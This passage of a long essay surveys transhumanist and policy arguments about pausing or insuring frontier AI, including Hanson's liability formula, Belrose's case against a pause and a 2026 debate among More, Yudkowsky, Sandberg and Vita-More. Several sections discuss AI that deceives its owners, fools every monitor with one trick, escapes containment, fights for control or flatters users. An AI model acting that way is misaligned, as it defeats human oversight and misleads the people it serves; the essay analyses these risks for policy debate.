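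Alexander applied this to civilisation. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, accidents will kill some people, but the rest will probably end up safe and rich. With ten technologies that could each kill everyone, at the same odds, the chance of survival is 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2005, when he argued that extinction ends the series of gambles. Alexander's version is harder for an advocate of progress to dismiss, because the Kelly gambler wants the fastest growth she can get and is not cautious by temperament.

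An enthusiast might reply that AI offers far better than even money. If a winning bet pays *b* times the stake, the best share becomes

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) ÷ *b*

A bigger prize raises this share, but never above *p*. A gambler with a 99% chance of winning an unlimited prize should still hold back 1% of her money.

The rule assumes that each doubling of her money is worth the same to her. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time. The economist Tyler Cowen once asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it, played repeatedly. After ten rounds, the average outcome would be about 1.2 Earths, but there would be only a 1-in-840 chance that any Earth was left. Most people would refuse to play, which suggests they don't judge such gambles by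 the average.

A more serious problem is that the rule is too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly gambler never stakes everything unless she is certain to win. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would therefore rule out a technology as firmly as a 50% chance. Alexander accepted that every technology carries some risk of destroying the world and that people should sometimes accept that risk. This requires a threshold, which the Kelly criterion does not provide. Aaronson had offered one of his own, saying he might accept a risk of up to 2% if humanity would then learn the answers to all its greatest questions. A civilisation that took 34 gambles of that size would have about a 50% chance of surviving them all.

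Some of Alexander's critics also denied that AI is a single bet. Researchers build one model at a time and can see how it behaves before they build a stronger one, much as a Kelly gambler bets more after she has won. This is a good reply as long as people can recover from any failure. But if some future model could kill everyone, having taken only small risks on earlier models would not make building that one less risky, and the reply works only if the danger shows clearly in those earlier models.

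### Payment before the catastrophe

Alexander's gambler risks her own money, whereas an AI company also risks the lives of people who never agreed to play. Soares thought that even a strict libertarian should object to this. His argument for what he called "apocalypse insurance" runs roughly as follows:

1. People must pay for the harm they do to others. If a factory's lead dust poisons the child next door, the owner owes damages.
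2. Some people could do more damage than they can pay for. Unless they carry liability insurance, they keep the gains if all goes well and leave others with the losses if it does not, which is an indirect form of theft.
3. Ordinary liability insurance does not help against extinction. An insurer would sell the policy cheaply, knowing that nobody could ever claim on it.
4. A company that wants to risk everyone's life must therefore pay everyone beforehand, at a price they would accept.

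Soares concluded that AI companies should either pay for the risk they create or stop, and he thought the risk was far too large for them to pay for. He did not expect anyone to adopt the scheme. In practice he favoured a worldwide shutdown enforced by governments, as a last resort, because no private institution could charge the companies. He wanted to show that libertarians can call for AI development to stop without making an exception to their principles.

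Some libertarians would reject the claim that imposing a risk on others without paying for it is a kind of theft. Murray Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty*, allowed people to use force only against open, immediate threats, because he feared that vague future dangers would excuse any tyranny. Walter Block, one of his followers, considered nuclear power legitimate despite its risks to neighbours. On their view, a laboratory violates nobody's rights until it hurts someone or is plainly about to. This rule is workable for trespass and assault, but it leaves people with no remedy against extinction.

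Even if the principle is right, someone has to set the price. Suppose the world is worth twenty years of its output, about $2,000 trillion, and companies pay for the risk in equal yearly instalments until 2100. In one tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance of human extinction from AI by that date at 0.38%, which would mean companies owe about $100 billion a year. At 10%, a common estimate among people who work on AI safety, they would owe $2.6 trillion a year. By the same calculation, anyone whose work had a 1-in-25-million chance of ending the world would owe about $1 million a year. A small laboratory could not pay that, and it would struggle to prove that its risk was lower.

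Letting everyone name their own price avoids official estimates, but it gives every person on Earth a veto. Fuller's compensation scheme has the same problem. If a court or agency sets the price, officials charge companies for harm they have not yet done, based on a disputed probability. Many libertarians want firm property rules to deny officials that kind of discretion. Soares suggested using large prediction markets to produce estimates, but these have the weakness that Bostrom had seen in bets on extinction.

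Soares would also let companies pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI creates. This opens a large loophole. A company that expects to own 10% of a vastly richer future could offer to keep only 9% and call the difference its premium. That premium would nominally exceed any sum in dollars, but the company would run the same risk as before. Without this option, though, the charge could ban an AI that had a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end poverty and disease, a gamble many people would accept without any payment.

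### Penalties for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, Hanson (2023) tried to avoid the need to agree on a probability of disaster. He was less worried than many about sudden doom, but he wanted a policy that would help greatly if the danger was real and impose little burden if it was not. He considered "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. For this to happen, the AI would have to find an unusually powerful improvement, develop goals radically different from its original ones, and hide its plans or resist its owners for long enough to win.

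Krishnan's formula, which More had quoted, used a similar list of conditions to make disaster look unlikely. Hanson drew a more useful conclusion. If a complete disaster requires so many things to go wrong, there should be many near misses in which only some of them do. People will survive those and can sue. Hanson therefore proposed that owners pay damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed minimum, *F* is a multiplier greater than 1, and *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

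- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose an AI does $10 million of damage and the fixed minimum is $1 million. The owner would owe the following.

| Conditions that contributed | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 3 |
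|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | $11 million |
| Four | $176 million | $891 million |
| All eight | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

The fixed minimum matters when a close call does little damage. With a multiplier of 2, if an AI met all eight conditions but stole only $10,000 before its owners stopped it, they would still owe $259 million. The multiplier also determines whether the rule is a strong incentive or closer to a ban. Hanson left both the minimum and the multiplier open, hoping that people who disagreed about doom could at least bargain over them.

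He would hold owners strictly liable, because nobody knows how much care is enough, and require them to have insurance to prove that they could pay. Yudkowsky, who wanted a complete halt, said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

One objection is that liability covers harms rather than risks. Hanson clarified that his formula applies only when an AI hurts someone, so if an AI tried to escape and hurt nobody, its owner would pay nothing. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil discussed a similar idea in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP about changing the law so that people can sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

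### A near-total ban or a modest improvement

The blogger Peter McCluskey at first thought Hanson's scheme amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection he preferred it to any likely pause. McCluskey's reply, also called *Foom Liability* (2023), proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He expected whoever had to pay the claims to study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees would. He also thought established companies would be less likely to use the rule to keep out competitors.

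Even $100 billion is tiny compared with the cost of extinction, and McCluskey guessed that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive. He thought this could still be enough, because he was mainly worried about overconfident laboratories. Such a laboratory might believe that its system could not kill everyone, while its insurer saw a 5% chance that the system would start a minor war. On a $100 billion policy, a 5% chance of a full claim means an expected loss of $5 billion. The laboratory would have to respond to a premium based on that loss, even if it thought the talk of extinction was absurd.

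McCluskey estimated what would happen if countries agreed on strict liability for such accidents.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Insurers refuse cover, and the rule becomes a permanent ban | 5% |
| A leaky ban delays AI by one to five years, and some reckless developers evade it | 55% |
| The rule delays AI by a year or two and improves safety at an acceptable cost | 10% |
| A few rich companies buy cover and carry on much as before | 10% |
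| Companies push ahead regardless of the cost | 20% |

He admitted that his numbers were only vague intuitions, but he put most of his probability on some kind of ban. He gave the requirement just a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, and thought that worth having because the situation looked so precarious to him.

McCluskey also suggested a penalty for a case that Hanson's formula probably would not cover, in which an AI gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, without clear harm to anyone innocent. His figure was about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. A court would need an injured person before it could award damages, so this penalty would be more like a regulatory fine. A government that wanted to discourage the most informative near misses would need a fine of this kind in addition to private lawsuits.

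### Whether anyone would sell the cover

By 2026 insurers were trying to avoid much smaller AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI could reportedly obtain only about $300 million of cover, or about 3% of McCluskey's lower figure of $10 billion.

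A requirement that nobody can meet works as a ban. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off the insurance that tankers carrying Iranian oil needed to dock at most major ports, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively a prohibited one. This should be awkward for opponents of central planning, because insurers can stop a technology without having to justify the restriction to anyone. Under More's principle, a government that makes insurance compulsory would have to justify any resulting ban as it would any other restriction.

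Some evidence suggests that insurers can price rare disasters. Cristian Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) reports that American insurers in the 1970s expected a serious nuclear incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government study at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, although he finished the research before he joined. The nuclear record supports insuring large but survivable accidents, but it is weaker support for insuring extinction, because no insurer would ever have to pay for it.

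Insurers may also spend money on the wrong things. Trout quotes two sceptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. He concedes that some cyber insurers have found lawyers a better investment than security, and have kept investigators' findings from their own clients to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He prefers a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies, whose members would lose money if one of them was careless. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar body that would enforce standards and review incidents. This arrangement would leave decisions to people who understand the technology but also share an interest in calling it safe.

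The closest practical proposal to Soares's demand for payment in advance came earlier, from Trout (2024). Developers of models above a certain size would pay a government agency a fee for each training run, based on the risk and preferably calculated from the computing power used. This solves the problem of collecting after a disaster. But the money would go to the agency rather than to the people at risk, and two companies using the same computing power would pay the same fee even if one was much more careful.

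CSIS wants the federal government to prepare a backstop, modelled on the one for nuclear power, for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. This would serve its purpose of making it easier for companies to adopt AI, but it would also transfer part of the risk to taxpayers. Soares's main complaint was that AI companies were already making other people bear their risks.

Liability has become popular with politicians who would dislike a pause. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and foresees conflicts over who will pay. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They hoped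 to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Such attacks are fairly close to the near misses Hanson had in mind. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft House bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. This is roughly the remedy More recommended, but none of these proposals would require a company to show before training that it could pay for a catastrophe.

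### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that the burden of proof falls on the campaign for a pause, not its opponents. Governments do not pause most new technologies, she argued, so advocates must show that the benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh the costs. This is More's presumption in favour of innovation. A commenter replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI's chance is significant has already met most of the burden. The reply is reasonable, but a significant risk does not show that a pause would reduce it, and Belrose's main argument was that a pause would make things worse.

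Belrose expected a pause to weaken research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers learn by testing a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed out that before 2020 they had no powerful models to study, and that the theoretical work of those years had mostly failed. She takes that failure as a reason to keep building models and learning from them. Soares, whose institute did much of the theoretical work, agrees that it failed but sees this as a reason to stop, because people still do not know how to build a safe superintelligence.

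Belrose also feared a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. Most proposals would limit software but let companies keep improving chips. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could train far stronger models almost at once, with little time to correct mistakes. This is a strong argument against a long pause that ends abruptly, but a much weaker one against the six months requested in the open letter, during which the same trend would improve chips by only about 15%.

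Belrose also predicted that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, where less careful people would do it. Even if every country joined a pause, she thought the global enforcement powers it required would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny, which she, like Bostrom, counted as an existential catastrophe. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of an existential disaster from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%.

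On those figures a pause would be much worse than no pause, even if it removed all the danger from AI. But the conclusion depends on both estimates. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 50% could accept her figure for tyranny and still prefer a pause. Critics also doubted that enforcement would require anything like a world government, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without one. Belrose considered an ordinary treaty possible but thought something much more powerful would probably be necessary.

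Some of her objections don't apply to the insurance schemes. A lawsuit after an accident requires no global authority, and researchers can keep testing stronger models as long as someone will insure them. But once a government requires insurance before training begins, it has to find out who is training what and stop anyone who is uninsured. McCluskey acknowledged that this would need an international agreement, and that some countries would tolerate insurers who could never pay a large claim. He judged an insurance requirement slightly harder to implement well than a direct pause or ban.

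## The January 2026 debate among former Extropians

Belrose thought enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny, and Soares thought nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence. On 9 January 2026, Max More, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians' mailing list, argued about both claims in an online discussion held by Humanity+, a transhumanist non-profit. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that the debate about AI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". She called the speakers longtime friends and did not expect them to reach a consensus.

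### Yudkowsky's book and More's essays

Four months earlier, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. According to a transhumanist's review in Mindplex, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), they called the competition to build one a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. They wanted a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

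The physicist Max Tegmark called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "the most important book of the decade". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's earlier writing, with premises they never fully explained. A reviewer for Lawfare thought the argument depended on three open factual questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

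More had spent 2025 arguing that AI would change the world more slowly than enthusiasts and pessimists expect. In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, published that June, he predicted a surge of progress instead of an explosion. Companies have to replace old systems and reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Countries will regulate AI differently, and people will take time to trust it. He also doubted that an AI as capable as a human would immediately turn into a superintelligence, since faster processing is not the same as a better understanding of intelligence. He had raised this doubt long before, and *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay that appears to be Yudkowsky's, quotes him and tries to answer him.

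Economic figures gave More some support. A reader commenting on his August essay, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, despite the internet and the smartphone. In a reply apparently written by him, More agreed that there was no sign yet of AI speeding up growth. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy within months. It is less reassuring about the danger Yudkowsky described, because a company has to persuade its staff and customers to use an AI, whereas an AI that had escaped its owners' control would not need anyone's approval.

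Later that year, in an essay listed in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, More criticized two historical analogies used to argue for pausing AI: the wartime worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom had used in 2002, and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. More objected that both cases involved small, controllable systems and risks that people could quantify, whereas AI is global, diffuse and inherently uncertain. He was right that a ban on AI would be harder to enforce than a ban on a few chemicals. But the uncertainty also counts against going ahead, because nobody can calculate the risk from a superintelligence the way physicists in 1945 could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite.

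### Machines that nobody can inspect

Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, gives the fullest account of the discussion. Yudkowsky's main argument concerned "black boxes", systems that engineers train on data but cannot see how they reach their decisions. More asked whether the danger came from today's language models in particular. Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would produce much the same problems. He said that engineers would have to start again with extremely different technology that they understood before a good outcome became thinkable. Having watched how people handled black boxes, he doubted they would manage even that.

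Researchers are trying to read the inner workings of existing models, but Yudkowsky did not expect this to be enough. He compared it to a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is cleverer than you and still getting cleverer. The comparison is convincing if the alien is already far ahead. Against a weaker opponent, reading its mind would be a large advantage, and people might use it to stop before the opponent became too strong.

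More found the book's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, because their conclusion was fixed in advance. He asked why several AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all turn against people, when some might settle for a good-enough result or trade one aim off against another. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but will not give you a billion dollars.

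The example shows that having many goals does not make anyone generous. However, Yudkowsky assumed that none of the thousand objectives is friendly, which is the assumption More was questioning. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone if doing so barely interfered with its other goals. Neither man could settle by analogy whether training reliably produces that much concern, or whether the concern survives as the AI becomes more powerful, because both depend on how AI systems develop.

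### A treaty with bombs

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He imagined the United States and China agreeing to ban anyone from building it, and North Korea breaking the ban. The two countries would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success even if it started a conventional war, provided humanity survived.

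Sandberg thought the idea less fanciful than it sounds, since treaties and their accompanying dull official documents influence how governments behave. But he expected enforcement to become harder because developers keep making AI smaller and more efficient, whereas nuclear weapons need enormous enrichment plants that inspectors can find.

More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. How far he is right depends on what hardware a dangerous system needs. A few governments could enforce a ban by inspecting chip factories and power stations if it needs a large data centre, but they would have to watch everyone if it could run on a home computer. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes both a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism and a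 ban that lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware. This is a change of emphasis from 2019, when he calculated the cost of having everyone wear a surveillance camera around their neck.

The computer scientist Mark Miller had made a different objection in a debate with Yudkowsky the year before. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller thought a ban would make it more likely that a single superintelligence would dominate the world, which he considered the greatest danger. He preferred to keep power spread among many people and systems.

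Yudkowsky placed more hope in making people smarter. "A lot of humans start out friendly," he said, and you can tell whether you have succeeded in making them smarter. He argued that a small AI saying the right things today doesn't show what it will do when it is far more intelligent. He was also fairly receptive to Sandberg's long-standing interest, whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that it still works as a mind. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies could modify one of the group, check the result and proceed slowly until they were smart enough to solve the alignment problem.

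The hope is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with his conclusion that biotechnology, like AI, needs to come under control. In reaching that conclusion he cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science", his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the joke is taken literally, raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would put as many people over the threshold as 22 years of decline in the minimum. He would need strict limits on biotechnology together with considerable freedom to use it on human brains.

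### Layers of cheese and a two-way bargain

Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky. He thought messy systems with unclear and changeable aims are closer to human brains than Yudkowsky's single-minded optimiser, and that nobody can prove them perfectly safe. He proposed the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which people stack several imperfect safeguards so that each covers the holes in the one before it.

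Suppose each safeguard stops 90% of dangerous failures, and the safeguards fail independently. Four of them let through

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 failure in 10,000. If an AI can deceive one monitor by a trick that works on all of them, however, the holes line up and the total protection may be little better than that of a single layer. Sandberg also conceded that the cheese eventually fails. With 10,000 dangerous failures, even four independent layers have a 63% chance of letting at least one through. Layers therefore make most sense against disasters that people survive, or as a way of gaining time. Yudkowsky simply replied that his book's title did not say that AI "might maybe possibly kill you".

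Sandberg said that nuclear weapons need control from above because markets do not protect anyone from them, whereas antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses roughly in check without it. He guessed that AI falls somewhere in between. He was more immediately worried about malicious people using AI, and said he had come close to making a bioweapon with the help of a language model. A biosecurity researcher he told about it was dismissive at first, then turned pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading.

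Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to what AI systems prefer instead of only making them obey. She thought the ability to express preferences might be enough to give a machine moral standing, whether or not it is conscious. She also made the practical argument that all relationships need some leeway, and that nobody wants to keep dealing with a partner who takes everything they can get.

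A bargain of this kind works as long as each side has something the other wants and cannot take. That is true of people and today's AI products, but may not be true of people and a superintelligence. More also complained that chatbots now call every question brilliant and every user right because their makers do not train them to think critically. This flattery makes bargaining harder still, because if a system has learned to please whoever is talking to it, the preferences it expresses are weak evidence of what it wants, or of whether it wants anything.

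### What a year of delay costs

More argued that any assessment of the risk from AI must also count the harm of going without it, though he did not claim that the risk was zero. Everyone is dying of ageing, he reasoned, so if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) could cure it, blocking AGI would also kill people. This applies his old argument about unseen losses from forgone opportunities to the largest possible case.

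About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion, which is 0.7%. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths at once, and that only people now alive count. Then a year's delay costs 0.7% of them their lives, and it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The exact condition is slightly kinder to delay. If *p* is the risk of extinction from launching now, *p*′ the risk after waiting, and *d* the share of people who die in the meantime, waiting breaks even when

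(1 − *p*′) × (1 − *d*) = 1 − *p*

When *p* is 50%, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points to be justified, because the AI would probably have killed half of the people who die during that year anyway. The table shows how far the risk must fall to justify longer delays, if deaths stay at 60 million a year.

| Risk if launched now | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 20 years | Needed after 50 years |
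|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 20% | 19.4% | 6.3% | Never worth it |
| 50% | 49.6% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| 98% | 97.99% | 97.7% | 96.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should reject a 20-year ban even if it would remove the danger, because 15% of the people now alive would die before it ended. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should accept a 50-year ban that barely improves the odds. More's argument is therefore strong against long delays when the risk is small, but has almost no force against someone who expects near-certain doom.

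More's prediction that AI will spread slowly is consistent with his argument. If a cure for ageing took twenty years to reach everyone after superintelligence arrived, many old people would die with or without a delay. But starting a year later would also mean finishing a year later, so the delay would still add roughly one year's deaths, at the end of the process instead of the beginning.

His doubts about language models are harder to reconcile with the argument. He told the others that these models were reaching the limits of scaling, were running out of good training data, and might not be the kind of system that produces superintelligence. If so, a ban on larger language models would not delay the cure much. He could reply that Yudkowsky's treaty also bans research into better algorithms, and so would block whatever route does lead to superintelligence.

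### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom examined the same problem in far more detail in early 2026. He compared humanity's choice about developing superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He thought this comparison was better than Russian roulette, which some writers use, because 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

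His simplest model asks only how long people can expect to live. Without superintelligence, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

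(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but the threshold depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as a life of 40. Bostrom acknowledged that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, for example, the threshold would drop to 83%, which is still a very high risk. Bostrom did not present the model as a policy.

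When he allowed for waiting while safety improved, the best delay was usually a few years at most. Delays were longest when safety improved at a moderate rate, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. In his more elaborate models, the best strategy was to move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study. He summed up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

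Bostrom's proposal is an attractive compromise between More and Yudkowsky, because it takes account of people who are dying now and still allows for a pause. It assumes that people can safely keep and examine the finished system, which Yudkowsky denies, and that the company holding it will wait while its competitors catch up. Bostrom's result could also differ from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

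*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Bostrom had counted them in "Astronomical Waste", which led him to accept delays of millions of years. In a note to the forum version of the new paper, he warned that it omits important factors and that he had left the analysis of existential risk for later work, which might never appear. He has thus not withdrawn the older argument, but anyone who reads only the new paper will get a very different impression of how long to wait.

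The mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper a case for AI accelerationism and found that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58, old enough that the argument from ageing should be fairly appealing, but he feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. Häggström and Bostrom could agree on every formula and still disagree about when to launch, because they assume different risks.

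### Wood's mice

In February 2026, David Wood proposed to weaken the argument by working on ageing directly. He suggested in *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) that people tolerate more risk from AI because they despair of curing ageing without it. He estimated that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day. At that rate, a superintelligence that cured only ageing would save 0.45% of humanity each year, which already lowers the break-even point below 0.7 percentage points.

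Wood is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which wants to combine treatments that repair different kinds of cellular damage. It tests them on ordinary mice aged 18 months, which normally live to about 30 months, and hopes to at least double their remaining lifespan. The human equivalent would be 50-year-olds living to 110 instead of 80. The first project tested four treatments between 2023 and 2025. Their benefits were additive but fell short of the goal, and a second project with eight treatments is in its pilot phase. Wood wants this research to proceed alongside AI regulation and selective pauses.

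He was asking readers for donations to his own foundation, which is a reason to discount his optimism about the mice somewhat. His timetable is also slow compared with many people's expectations for AI. He hoped for the decisive mouse result by the end of 2030 and imagined treatments in 2040 that take ten years off a person's biological age.

Bostrom's analysis still gives the proposal some support, because people could change their minds before the treatments arrive. Suppose everyone became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Fifty years of waiting would then carry about the same risk of death as ten years do now, and most people could expect to live to see a much safer launch. But in his models, lower death rates lengthened the best pause only moderately unless people also discounted later years of life by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Results from Wood's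 mice would therefore make waiting less risky without settling how long to wait.

### "Nothing truly novel"

More told the others in January that language models had not done anything truly novel. That was no longer true by the autumn. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to get even slightly better approximations than standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". Another result was a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from the previous record.

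More results followed in November, when Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and researchers had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

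More was describing the models of January, but he offered their lack of novelty as a reason to think that this line of development would not lead to superintelligence. That forecast now looks much weaker. Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved a Millennium Problem, both of which had happened by September. He criticised people who respond to each such event by choosing a new test.

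More's argument about economic friction holds up better. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but testing a cure for ageing requires giving it to living creatures and waiting. The results also make his argument about ageing more pressing, since a machine that can invent a strange new code might also find a strange new therapy. They bring both the benefits and the danger closer, so neither side has reason to be complacent.

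### Predictions and values

Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." Much of the evidence supports him. Miller and Yudkowsky had similar long-term goals but reached opposite conclusions about a ban because they expected it to have different effects. None of the four speakers wanted AI to wipe out humanity. At a risk of 98%, a person who cares only about people now alive should accept a long delay just as readily as someone who cares about all future generations.

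Values do make a difference at lower risks. Suppose two people agree that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that a 20-year ban would cut it to 10%. Launching now would bring the benefits of superintelligence to an expected 6.6 billion people alive today (80% of 8.2 billion). Waiting would bring them to 6.3 billion (90% of the 7 billion still living). Someone who counts only the living should launch, whereas someone who counts future generations should wait, since waiting halves the chance that there will be none. Yudkowsky had written in 2005 that the species must survive "at all costs", while More talked about the people who are dying.

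They may also disagree about tyranny, both in their predictions of how likely a treaty is to produce a world dictatorship and in their values about how much freedom to give up for survival. The reviewer at Mindplex regards AIs as humanity's "mind children", a view also expressed in the newsletter Turing Church, so a future that belongs to AIs seems less of a loss to him than to Yudkowsky.

The largest omission from Yudkowsky's remark is the burden of proof. When More called the book's scenarios compelling but unproven, he was asking those who want a ban to show that the danger is real, whereas Yudkowsky expects builders to show that their systems are safe. The two men could therefore share every value and estimate and still disagree about whether a builder may go ahead.

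## Whether More's components permit limits on frontier AI today

Most of Max More's ten components of 2008 would cause little dispute if a government applied them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Hardly anyone objects to simple methods or to hearing from the people affected. Whether the principle permits limits depends on the components about the burden of proof, priorities, proportionality, the downsides of restriction and later review, each of which can be read permissively or cautiously.

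### The burden of proof

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed. More's first component allows developers to go ahead while the evidence is inconclusive, whereas the Statement would keep the ban in force. Because scientists still disagree about the danger, the choice between these rules largely determines whether development may proceed.

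The second condition departs furthest from More, whose components require that everyone affected be heard but don't let them veto a technology. If scientists came to agree that a particular design was safe but most voters still disliked the idea, the signatories would keep the ban, and More would object that a safe technology was being forbidden for being unpopular. The best defence of the condition is that superintelligence would change everyone's life even if it went well, and nobody could opt out. For now the public leans towards the signatories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the institute's own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

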